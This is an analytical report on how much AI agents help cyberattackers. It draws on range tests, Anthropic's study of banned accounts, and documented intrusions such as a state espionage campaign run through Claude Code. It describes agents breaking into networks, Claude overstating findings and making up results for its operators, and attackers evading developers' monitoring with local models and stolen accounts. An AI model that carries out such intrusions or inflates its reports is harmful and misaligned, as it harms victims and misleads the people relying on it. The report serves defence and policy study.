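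The American consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 AI models on attacking a network, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Claude Mythos took administrator control every time it started with a stolen employee login, and it was the only model that also broke in and took over without one. Three others took full control of the network, evidently when they had the login. For those three, success depended on having a login, which attackers can buy from other criminals.

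A model's score also depended on its scaffolding, the software used with it. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th, but that ranking no longer held after Booz Allen paired it with inexpensive attack software. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk. The company sells cyber services and has since revised its rankings, so the order of the models matters less than the general point about scaffolding. A novice may become more dangerous when someone else publishes better software, even if the model stays the same.

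The cost would not stop many novices either. The $1,000 that RAND allows for an OC1 operation would pay for twenty runs at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run.

### Many attacks at once

Mid-tier criminals can already carry out most of these stages, so agents help them mainly by saving labour. Anthropic has run several copies of Claude at once in hacking competitions and notes that adding agents is easier than finding more experts. Recruiting is also hard for a ransomware gang, since every new member needs training and could talk to the police.

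Murray and colleagues estimated that a ten-person gang makes about 200 attempts a year. At $50 each, 200 agent runs would cost $10,000, which a group at this level could afford. If work inside the network takes 60% of the gang's time (another invented figure), agents that did all of it would let the gang attack two and a half times as many companies.

Cheaper models could lead attackers to accept a lower success rate. AISI put the cost of a full-length run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro gets less far than the other two, so its price alone doesn't make it useful. But a gang that doesn't care which company it hits can tolerate many failures. If its agent had a one in ten chance against each company, as Kimi K3 did on the range, it would take over about 20 of every 200 it attacked.

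Running more copies of an agent helps less against a single target than across many, because copies of the same model may all fail for the same reason. It therefore helps criminals looking for any weak company more than it helps spies with a specific target.

### Unknown flaws and state attackers

The tests are less relevant to states, which already have people who can work their way through a network. A more relevant test for states is whether AI can find unknown software flaws and turn them into exploits. Anthropic initially withheld Mythos Preview from public release partly because attackers could use it for this, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

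The joint assessment of Kimi K3 tested the second half of that work, writing a working exploit for a flaw the model is given. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in about 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did so in none. Because the models were given the flaws, the test can't show whether they would discover new ones. Zero Energy doesn't show this either, because an unplanned route through a network can consist entirely of known weaknesses and configuration mistakes.

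Most states may be short of experts rather than unknown flaws. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this shortage has limited what cyber operations achieve more than anything else, and that AI will matter mainly by easing it. Smeets also considers people the most important part of an operation. If they are right, the states that gain most from agents could be those that have set up a cyber command but rarely carry out major operations, because they have fewer experts than the leading states.

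Cooling Tower, the industrial range, is relevant to sabotage, where attackers were limited mainly by their knowledge of the target's equipment. After breaking in, Sandworm needed months to learn to operate the Ukrainian grid's control software, while Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower within a single run. But an agent on a range can make mistakes without consequences. Wrong network addresses kept the 2016 grid attack from causing lasting damage, and an attacker in a real plant may get only one chance to find such an error.

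### What simulated networks leave out

The most important omission from AISI's published ranges is active defenders, whether people or software. There is also no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can try one thing after another until something works. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5% risk that defenders would notice and shut the intruder out, only 19% of otherwise successful attacks would finish, and a success rate of 60% would fall to 12%. With a 2% risk per step, it would fall to 31%.

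How much this matters depends on the victim. Many small companies have nobody watching the network at night, so an attack that takes five hours could be over by morning. The undefended ranges are reasonable evidence about such companies, which are also the easiest targets for novices, but much weaker evidence about a bank or a defence ministry. AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and Zero Energy's stronger controls only partly resolve that uncertainty. The NCSC still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in response to the new result, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

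*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which agents both attacked and defended, and the results challenged the assumption that AI favours the attacker. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the results may not show who would win today, but they are a good reason to test both sides together. Some researchers have begun to build such tests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an agent took over two simulated networks when nobody opposed it, but both exercises began after an earlier break-in, so this result also provides little evidence about whether agents can break in.

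Real attackers have to find their own way into an unfamiliar target. The security company Wiz tested three 2025 models on ten challenges modelled on real flaws. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* found that the agents did well on directed tasks but worse with less direction. SC Media reports that each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much without a defined starting point. That increase would hardly deter anyone, since a success that cost $50 would still cost at most $125. The drop in performance matters more, because agents tended to repeat a failed method where people would try something else.

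A test on a live company-style network gives some evidence in the other direction. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared agents with penetration testers, who are paid to break into systems with the owner's permission. They report that purpose-built agents could outperform 90% of these professionals. Agents can therefore cope with a network that nobody designed as a puzzle. But a penetration test mainly measures how well someone finds and demonstrates weaknesses, while an intruder also has to avoid getting caught and use the access to achieve something.

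The ranges also stop at takeover, before a criminal has earned anything. A ransomware gang still has to persuade its victims to pay and then launder the money. If a gang's negotiators can handle 20 victims a year and its agents break into 100 companies, the gang can negotiate with only 20 of them that year. This makes the ranges a poor guide to criminal income. The omission matters little for a novice who wants to destroy files or a state that wants to steal documents, because neither needs the victim to pay.

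## What banned users asked AI to do

Tests on simulated networks measure only what AI agents can do for an attacker. AI developers have some evidence of what attackers use AI for, because they can see what people ask their models to do and can ban those who use them for hacking. The most detailed published analysis is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which sorts the activity of 832 banned accounts by the tactics and techniques in the MITRE catalogue.

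### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic banned these accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks and its own investigators found malicious cyber activity. Guru and colleagues left out other accounts banned in the same period that had too little detail to map. They summarised what each remaining account had done, extracted the techniques, and matched them to the 14-tactic version of the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

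The data overrepresents people who left a long record of activity. Someone who asked three vague questions probably isn't in it, and neither is anyone Anthropic failed to notice.

Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. Threat was worth up to 35 points and covered the user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. What Anthropic calls vulnerability was worth up to another 35 and covered how far the model could enable the harm and how easily the user could automate it through the interface. Actual or potential impact was worth up to 30. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

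Because the risk score adds threat, vulnerability and impact, an account can score above average even when its impact is zero. Suppose someone uses Claude to write working malware, but investigators find no victim. With invented scores of 25 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, the account gets 55 points, compared with the study's average of 46.8. Multiplying the parts would give zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition to keep such cases visible, and they acknowledge that the score therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A high-risk account may belong to someone who could never complete an attack chain.

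### Mostly preparation

The table gives the share of accounts that used Claude for each kind of work.

| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Malware and evasion overlap because the most common form of evasion was disguising malicious code so that security software wouldn't recognise it. Almost 65% of accounts used Claude for that. This work belongs to the weaponisation stage of the kill chain, which most often accounted for a large share of the cost in the Google survey by Rodriguez and colleagues.

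Some of the 55.9% mapped to data collection were probably still preparing. Attackers collect data after a break-in, but a user can write a file-collecting program long before breaking into anything, and that work would still be mapped to a collection technique.

Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact together made up 8.7% of all observations. Lateral movement accounted for 0.7%, or about 100 observations from 54 accounts.

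Anthropic gave eleven months of these data to Verizon, an American telecoms company that publishes a yearly report on data breaches. According to theCUBE Research, most of the AI-assisted malware work in Verizon's report used well-known techniques that already had many public examples, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved less common ones. Verizon judged that AI was mainly automating and scaling methods that defenders already know how to detect, but warned that this view might be obsolete (CGTN, 2026). Many of these users could presumably have found or rented something similar elsewhere. If so, AI gave them more throughput uplift than capability uplift.

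### Changes during the year

Guru and colleagues compared the first six months with the second. Account discovery (finding which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and capability development, which includes writing malware, fell by 12%. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter companion piece, interprets this as a move from getting into networks to working inside them. It adds that AI can now do such work for less sophisticated attackers. The change in techniques is too small to support much of that argument. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and Guru and colleagues describe the concentration on early stages as stable. A program can also include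 automated exfiltration, like data collection, before it has infected anyone.

The rise in risk ratings is much larger. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the margin of error for the difference would be around 7 percentage points, so a rise of nearly 23 points is too large to be due to chance. But counting the accounts above a cut-off can make a moderate change in scores look large. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (a figure invented for illustration), the average would have to rise by only about 6 points out of 100 to move the share above the cut-off from 33% to 56%.

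The score could have risen 6 points without any change in the attackers. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, either by catching more serious users or by giving investigators more evidence about what each one did. Better models could also raise the score directly, because up to 35 points depend on what the model and its interface make possible. The rise is therefore poor evidence that AI made attackers more dangerous, since the score already includes AI's contribution.

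A switch to more automated interfaces is a less likely explanation, even though using an agentic coding tool adds more points than using a chat window, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between users of different interfaces.

### Skill and orchestration

Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score. Differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. Skill also made little difference to how many techniques people used Claude for. The least skilled averaged about 16 and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic.

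This is reasonable evidence that beginners ask for help with nearly as many parts of an attack as experts do, but much weaker evidence that skill has stopped mattering. The rest of the score doesn't measure success, so the correlation can't show whether skilled users' attacks worked more often. The skill grades also differ from the three tiers, which depend on what people could do without AI. The grades are based on prompts and tool use, so they may partly reflect Claude's skill instead of the user's.

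Grading errors would also make the relation look weaker than it is. If 60% of the variation in each measure were real and the rest random error, a true correlation of about 0.47 would appear as 0.28.

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 10.5 points higher on average than the others. Part of this gap may result from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues give lateral movement one of the highest risk weights. The grade for technical skill also depends on how much expertise a request requires, and moving through a network requires more than writing a phishing email.

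Guru and colleagues argue that attackers now differ more in orchestration than in skill. Orchestration here means building scaffolding that lets an agent connect the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. Their main example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It used 30 techniques and got the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

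The data can't really be used to test this claim, because MITRE's catalogue has no entry for orchestration. The 13,873 observations therefore don't show how many accounts used it or whether those accounts were the dangerous ones. The campaign was also state-sponsored, and its operators may well have been both skilled and good at orchestration.

The argument is more convincing as a forecast. Scaffolding made a large difference in Booz Allen's tests, and attackers can download it rather than build it. Google has already seen attackers use open-source attack frameworks against an American aerospace organisation (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Once such software is easy to get, orchestration will also be a poor way to distinguish skilled attackers from unskilled ones.

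### Why a common request may not be a limit

The table does not show that malware is the hard part for attackers, that lateral movement gives them little trouble, or that AI is no use for lateral movement.

People often ask AI for what is convenient. An experienced programmer may have it write malware because that is quicker than typing, and Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled forum users mostly had the scripts they needed before AI. The way people use AI also may not match how attackers get in. According to theCUBE Research, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted initial access techniques in the data Verizon used, but Verizon found that exploiting software flaws had become the most common way into organisations. These findings don't conflict, because they cover different sets of attackers, but heavy use of AI for phishing doesn't show that attackers depend on phishing.

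A rare request is even harder to interpret, because most people may never reach the stage where they would make it. Suppose 1,000 people use a model for hacking and only 100 of them get into a network. If 65 of those 100 ask for help with lateral movement, almost two-thirds of the people who could use the help have asked for it, but they make up only 6.5% of all users, the same share as in Anthropic's data.

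Bans bias the figures in the same direction. If an attack takes three weeks of preparation and one week inside the network, and Anthropic bans the user after two weeks, it will have a record of the malware but not of the later stages. Lateral movement will therefore look rarer as Anthropic gets better at catching people early.

A user who does get into a network may still not ask AI for help with lateral movement. Existing tools may be good enough, the model may have refused or given bad advice last time, or the user may not know what to ask for. The 6.5% figure is therefore compatible both with lateral movement being the limiting stage for novices, as the evidence from before AI suggests, and with it being no obstacle at all.

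OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Someone who writes malware with Claude and then uses another company's model inside a victim's network would appear in Anthropic's data only as a malware writer.

Skilled attackers have good reason to avoid monitored models. The Russian-speaking hackers Otto describes used models hosted on local machines alongside frontier ones, and developers cannot see what people ask a model running on their own computer. Others buy access in someone else's name. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that criminal-market prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. If the best attackers are missing from Anthropic's sample, the sample covers too narrow a range of skill, which would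 also tend to weaken the correlation between skill and risk.

The study is much better evidence of what attackers have tried than of whether they succeeded. At least 54 accounts used a mainstream model for lateral movement by March 2026, so some attackers were already using AI for a stage where the NCSC had forecast little or no uplift. We don't know how many of the 54 accounts belonged to novices or how many succeeded.

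A developer would need to follow users over time to find the limiting stage from this kind of data. Those who keep returning to the same problem without solving it are probably stuck at that stage. A count of accounts per technique doesn't separate them from users who asked once, got an answer and moved on.

### What OpenAI and Google have found

OpenAI and Google mostly describe cases and general trends, so their reports don't show how common each kind of request is. But they often say whether a user seems to work for a state or a criminal group, and Anthropic's published percentages aren't broken down that way.

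OpenAI's October 2025 cases suggest that criminal and state-linked users asked for similar things. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups who asked for help with remote-control malware, password stealers, and avoiding detection. OpenAI also banned Chinese-language users whose activity fitted the needs of Chinese state intelligence and who used ChatGPT for phishing and writing scripts. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Korean-language users, whose activity overlapped with a campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea, asked for help with malware, command and control, and phishing, according to OpenAI.

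These requests mostly concern preparation and entry, as in Anthropic's data. IT Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who added AI to their existing workflows. Much of what OpenAI has published in 2026 covers other kinds of misuse. The case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mainly about romance scams and covert propaganda, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an October report on Russian and Iranian influence campaigns.

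Google's reports include more about government-backed groups. In late 2025, many of these groups were using AI throughout their attacks, especially for reconnaissance and social engineering, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. By May 2026, groups linked to China and North Korea were showing significant interest in finding software flaws and writing exploits, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. That month, Google also announced that it had found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and that it believed AI had helped develop the exploit.

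This looks like a move towards the work where AI could help states most. It doesn't show that a lack of exploits had been limiting them, because an agency short of experts might use AI to find flaws and free its staff for other work.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking attackers, wrote in November 2025 that the criminal market in AI tools had made it easier for unskilled and poorly funded people to start carrying out attacks. This market makes it harder to learn what such people need by studying AI developers' records. If one skilled person uses Claude to write malware and sells it to 200 beginners, Anthropic may see only the seller's requests, even though the buyers carry out the attacks.

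## Intrusions carried out with AI

Anthropic's records of banned users rarely show whether an attack worked, but investigators of break-ins can sometimes follow an attack from the choice of target to its effect on the victim. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 include attacks by a low-skilled criminal, a hacker of unknown skill and two groups linked to states.

### A state espionage campaign

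In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

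Human operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for flaws, and wrote and tested exploits. Once inside, it collected passwords, worked out which systems they opened, moved to other machines, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in, using stolen passwords to go further, and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

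Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If this saved the attackers the same share of their labour, they could run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff. The real saving was probably smaller. Anthropic based its estimate partly on the speed and number of requests, and an AI that sends several requests a second can account for most of the activity without saving as large a share of the labour. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so it may have missed work the attackers did elsewhere, such as building the scaffolding.

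Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as important turned out to be public information. The operators therefore had to check its results, which takes people who can tell a real finding from a false one. A state group has such people, but a novice might have believed the false reports. Anthropic argues that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale, but the errors it reported are a reason to doubt that this was already true in 2025. They are a weaker reason now, because newer agents have taken over whole simulated networks, which they could hardly do if they regularly mistook failures for successes.

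Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days. This was probably too late for some victims, because the group seems to have passed its access to other teams after collecting the information it wanted. Anthropic doesn't explain why most of the 30 targets escaped, so it's unclear from this case which stage stopped the group at those targets.

The group relied mostly on free, widely available hacking tools and put its own development work into connecting them to Claude. This fits Smeets and Sulmeyer's view that states have a greater shortage of skilled people than of exploits.

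### A low-skilled attacker and 600 firewalls

A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, so an intruder who controls it has a way in. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (Amazon Web Services, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, or about 15 a day. Amazon believes the attacker was one person or a small group with low to medium technical skill who wanted money.

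The attacker looked for devices that were reachable from the internet and had weak passwords and no second login check. They didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Amazon could see how the attacker used AI because they had left their plans, code and victims' data on a public server. They used at least two commercial AI services to write tools, plan attacks and supply commands. In one case, they gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network and asked how to reach the machines they couldn't get into.

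At several organisations, the attacker took over the central directory of user accounts and copied all the login data in it. So a person of limited skill managed lateral movement on real networks in early 2026. The NCSC had forecast that AI would give novices no help with this stage for two years, a period that was just ending. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting files, but Amazon reports no ransom demand.

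The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest routes. They could not fix a broken exploit or think of another approach when the AI's plan didn't fit what they found. Their notes describe one victim's important systems as well protected. AWS confirms that the attacker tended to give up on better-defended networks and look for easier ones.

With AI advice, this attacker could therefore get almost to the final stage on a weak network, but still lacked the practical skill needed on a strong one. RAND's human trial showed a similar contrast between its easiest attack chain and the harder ones. In both cases, a person had to adapt the AI's advice when something went wrong, which an agent can now often do by itself. The attacker's success rate inside the networks is unknown, because Amazon doesn't say how many organisations had their directories taken over, and some organisations owned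 several of the 600 firewalls.

### More than 100 company websites

In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen copies of an open-source AI platform that hackers were using and had accidentally left visible on the internet, which let him watch them work. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal, describes the most active hacker, a Chinese speaker who began attacking American, Canadian, Australian and Japanese shopping sites on 25 September. Within about three weeks, the hacker's agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere.

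The hacker wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions outlining their preferred tactics. The agents, which seemed to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, did almost everything else. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so 100 took about 2,300 hours, which would be more than a year of full-time work for one person at the same speed. Fagerland estimated the AI bill at $5,000, or $50 per success.

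This was an OC2 operation on RAND's scale, judging by time and money, but the hacker's own skill is unclear. Short instructions can come from a beginner or from an expert who knows exactly what to ask for. The agents showed considerable skill in at least one case. After finding no weakness in a large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel with a subtle flaw and got in after hours of trial and error. The firewall attacker had been unable to change approach like this earlier in the year.

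The agents got into about 8% of the sites they tried, at an average cost of about $4 per attempt. At that price, this success rate is enough for a criminal who will take any victim, but not for someone who wants to get into a particular company.

Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the agents took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site stood alone and held only product support information, and the engine maker Cummins said a supplier ran the affected site. These companies have an interest in playing down the damage, but a public website is often separate from the systems a ransomware gang needs to reach. The campaign is much better evidence about initial access than about later stages.

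Some other attackers got further. Another hacker whom Fagerland watched stole a large amount of credit card data. In August, the company Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations. In September, it documented a series of attacks by AI agents that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 card records.

### The Binance theft

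On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported the same month that Binance's own investigation found the attackers had prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews, and had hijacked an AI tool.

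The tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that this was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, the attackers benefited from an AI tool that Binance had brought into its own systems. They did not need a better model than anyone else had, so the theft is not a case of uplift. Hijacking such a tool may be more like winning over an employee than hiring a skilled hacker.

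The preparation took months of human work, whereas an agent took 23 hours to get into a vulnerable website. This suggests that a valuable, specific target still takes time to reach, as the Ukrainian power companies did in 2015. But the attackers must have started preparing well before October, probably before AI attack tools were as widespread as they are now, so the case doesn't rule out that AI could have shortened the work.

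Unlike the other operations, this one reached its financial objective. The thieves may still have trouble laundering the money.

### The rise in autumn 2026

On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolding that lets AI agents carry out attacks and was originally intended for authorised security testing.

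According to Martin, the agency thinks these frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. They exploit weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the effects on victims ranged from outages to system takeovers. It also describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. The agent broke in within 90 minutes.

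The NCSC wrote that the tools these agents use offer no new capability to a typical attacker, but also that the frameworks provide "an uplift in capability". These statements can both be true because the effect depends on the attacker's skill. A professional who already knows the tools saves time (throughput uplift), while a novice who never learned them can now get results from them (capability uplift).

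On 5 December, the FBI issued a similar warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). It said that attackers had used AI since at least October for several stages of intrusions, from reconnaissance to exfiltration, against governments, police forces and other critical infrastructure around the world. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI announced no arrests and didn't name the agencies affected. The FBI also didn't say how many incidents there were. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

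The spread of free scaffolding may explain the timing. The framework at the centre of the FBI's warning came out in July, and attackers were misusing it by August. Its page on the code-sharing site GitHub disappeared on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 control panels for the framework visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the page came down. Some belong to researchers and authorised testers, so this isn't a count of attackers.

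Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance companies about October. Most reported sharp increases, though not all of them measured the same thing.

| Company | Incidents in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Up by about two-thirds | October 2025 or a similar period |
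| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos, Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

Among the seven companies whose figures can be compared directly with October 2025, the median increase is Rapid7's 41%. Rapid7 attributes its increase to a climb that lasted all year, so the new frameworks can't account for all of it. Judging by Rapid7's figures, AI also seems to have mainly brought more attacks rather than more damaging ones. In Murray and colleagues' formula, that means more attackers or more attempts, with little change in the damage per success.

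Requests for help rose even more than incidents at some companies. GuidePoint Security had five times as many calls from regular customers, and Wiz had three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches. Requests can overstate the rise in attacks when companies are turning victims away, because a victim who calls four companies counts four times. The number of incidents a company handles can understate it, because a team with no spare staff can't take on more cases.

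Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% the year before. If the number of other breaches stayed the same, breaches through flaws rose by about 80%. But the share would also have reached 31% if breaches through flaws had stayed level and all others had fallen by 44%. The figure also includes attacks without AI, so it is consistent with AI having made flaws easier to exploit, but doesn't prove it.

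### Attacks that investigators miss

Anthropic uncovered the espionage campaign because it was running the model, Amazon uncovered the firewall attacks by finding an unprotected server, and Fagerland uncovered the website attacks by finding a control panel open to the internet. All three were outsiders who saw the attacker's side of the operation. A careful group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers and secured its servers would have avoided all three kinds of detection. The known cases therefore probably include too many careless attackers relative to skilled ones.

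This also complicates the NCSC's finding that AI-assisted attacks are noisy and easy to detect. Noisy attacks are the easiest for the agency to find, so its evidence may be missing quieter ones.

In the three campaigns that outsiders uncovered, investigators had direct evidence of AI use, such as prompts, plans or the agents' own activity. More often they have to infer it from the victim's records. The FBI lists rapid decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords as typical signs. But an investigator may mistake a fast conventional automated tool for an AI agent, or a deliberately slow agent for a person. Now that investigators expect AI, they may also report it more often, which would make AI-assisted attacks seem to increase even if their number stayed the same.

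Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that the British prime minister also blamed AI for an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, as did the Canadian government for attacks on its digital infrastructure. Such statements need evidence, because a victim may prefer to blame new technology rather than an old weakness it failed to fix.

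### What still limits attackers

Finding and exploiting known weaknesses now takes little effort. Some agents have done it without a malicious user. According to Martin's September report, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. For a criminal who will attack any company, initial access is therefore much less of a limit than it was before AI.

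Better-defended targets are still harder to break into. The firewall attacker gave up on them, the website agents failed at more than nine in ten sites, and Rapid7 saw no increase in severe incidents. These results don't show how well the best current models would do against a strong defence, because the firewall attacks were in early 2026 and many attackers use cheap models. According to Johnson, CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui told a conference that even older models become powerful hacking tools with sophisticated scaffolding.

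Noise hardly matters to someone attacking a small company that doesn't monitor its network, or to a gang that will reveal itself in a ransom note anyway. It matters more to a spy who wants to read a ministry's documents for years, because detection could end that access. GTG-1002 used Claude for the break-ins and the first collection of data, then seems to have handed the access to other teams. The NCSC warns that future frameworks could be quieter, so noise may not help defenders for long.

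Some gangs may now be limited by how fast they can collect ransoms. Guy Segal, the head of Sygnia, told Reuters about an American company that agreed to pay a ransom in October. The gang replied that it was too busy and asked the company to wait. This is one anecdote from an executive whose company sells help to victims, but it would fit if AI agents speed up break-ins while people still have to negotiate each payment.

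A hacker who got past this limit could earn far more than the AI costs. If just one of the website campaign's 100 break-ins had led to a ransom of $165,000, the average that Murray and colleagues estimate, the hacker would have earned 33 times the AI bill. But another break-in, at a cost of $50, would add little to the income of a hacker who can't get from a website to a company's important files, or of a gang with no time to negotiate.

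## Which stages safeguards should target

AI developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Some thresholds specify the kind of attacker the model would help, which suggests whose limits the developer worries AI could remove.

### Whom the thresholds concern

| Developer | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "small organizations"; at the top tier, a model that attacks without human help | "novice actors" making known threats; "an expert" making new ones |
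| Anthropic | No threshold in its main policy | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; "a well-resourced team" for new weapons |
| Google | No attacker named | "low to medium resourced actors" |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyberattacks and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches the second cyber tier if it gives small organisations substantial help by "removing existing bottlenecks" to larger operations. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems by itself, or if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system. The third tier matches the "Critical" level in the company's older safety policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model at that level.

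Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches a second threshold, for new weapons, if a team with millions of dollars and recent doctorates could use it instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred relevant specialists. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate framework, which it publishes to comply with California law.

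Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, bases its cyber threshold on the harm attacks would do, regardless of who carries them out.

Beginners appear in the biological thresholds but not in the cyber ones because of the scale of harm, even though agents have probably made more difference to novice hackers than to anyone else. OpenAI's framework is for risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. In the model by Murray and colleagues, the typical ransomware attack on a small company costs about $800,000, so it would take about 1,250 of them to reach $1 billion. A beginner with a capable agent could rob many small companies without coming near that total. Developers' usage rules also prohibit such crimes, but their thresholds are a poor guide to how much protection small companies need.

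None of these misuse thresholds refers to states. Google notes that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but gives this as a reason to protect the model from theft. A state that stole a model's files could run it without the developer's safeguards, so refusing requests does little against the most capable attackers.

The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares novices in biology with people who have the tools of 2021, and Google compares attackers with what they could do without generative AI. These baselines help track the uplift from AI as a whole, but a safeguard on one model can only remove help that attackers can't get elsewhere today.

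### Four conditions

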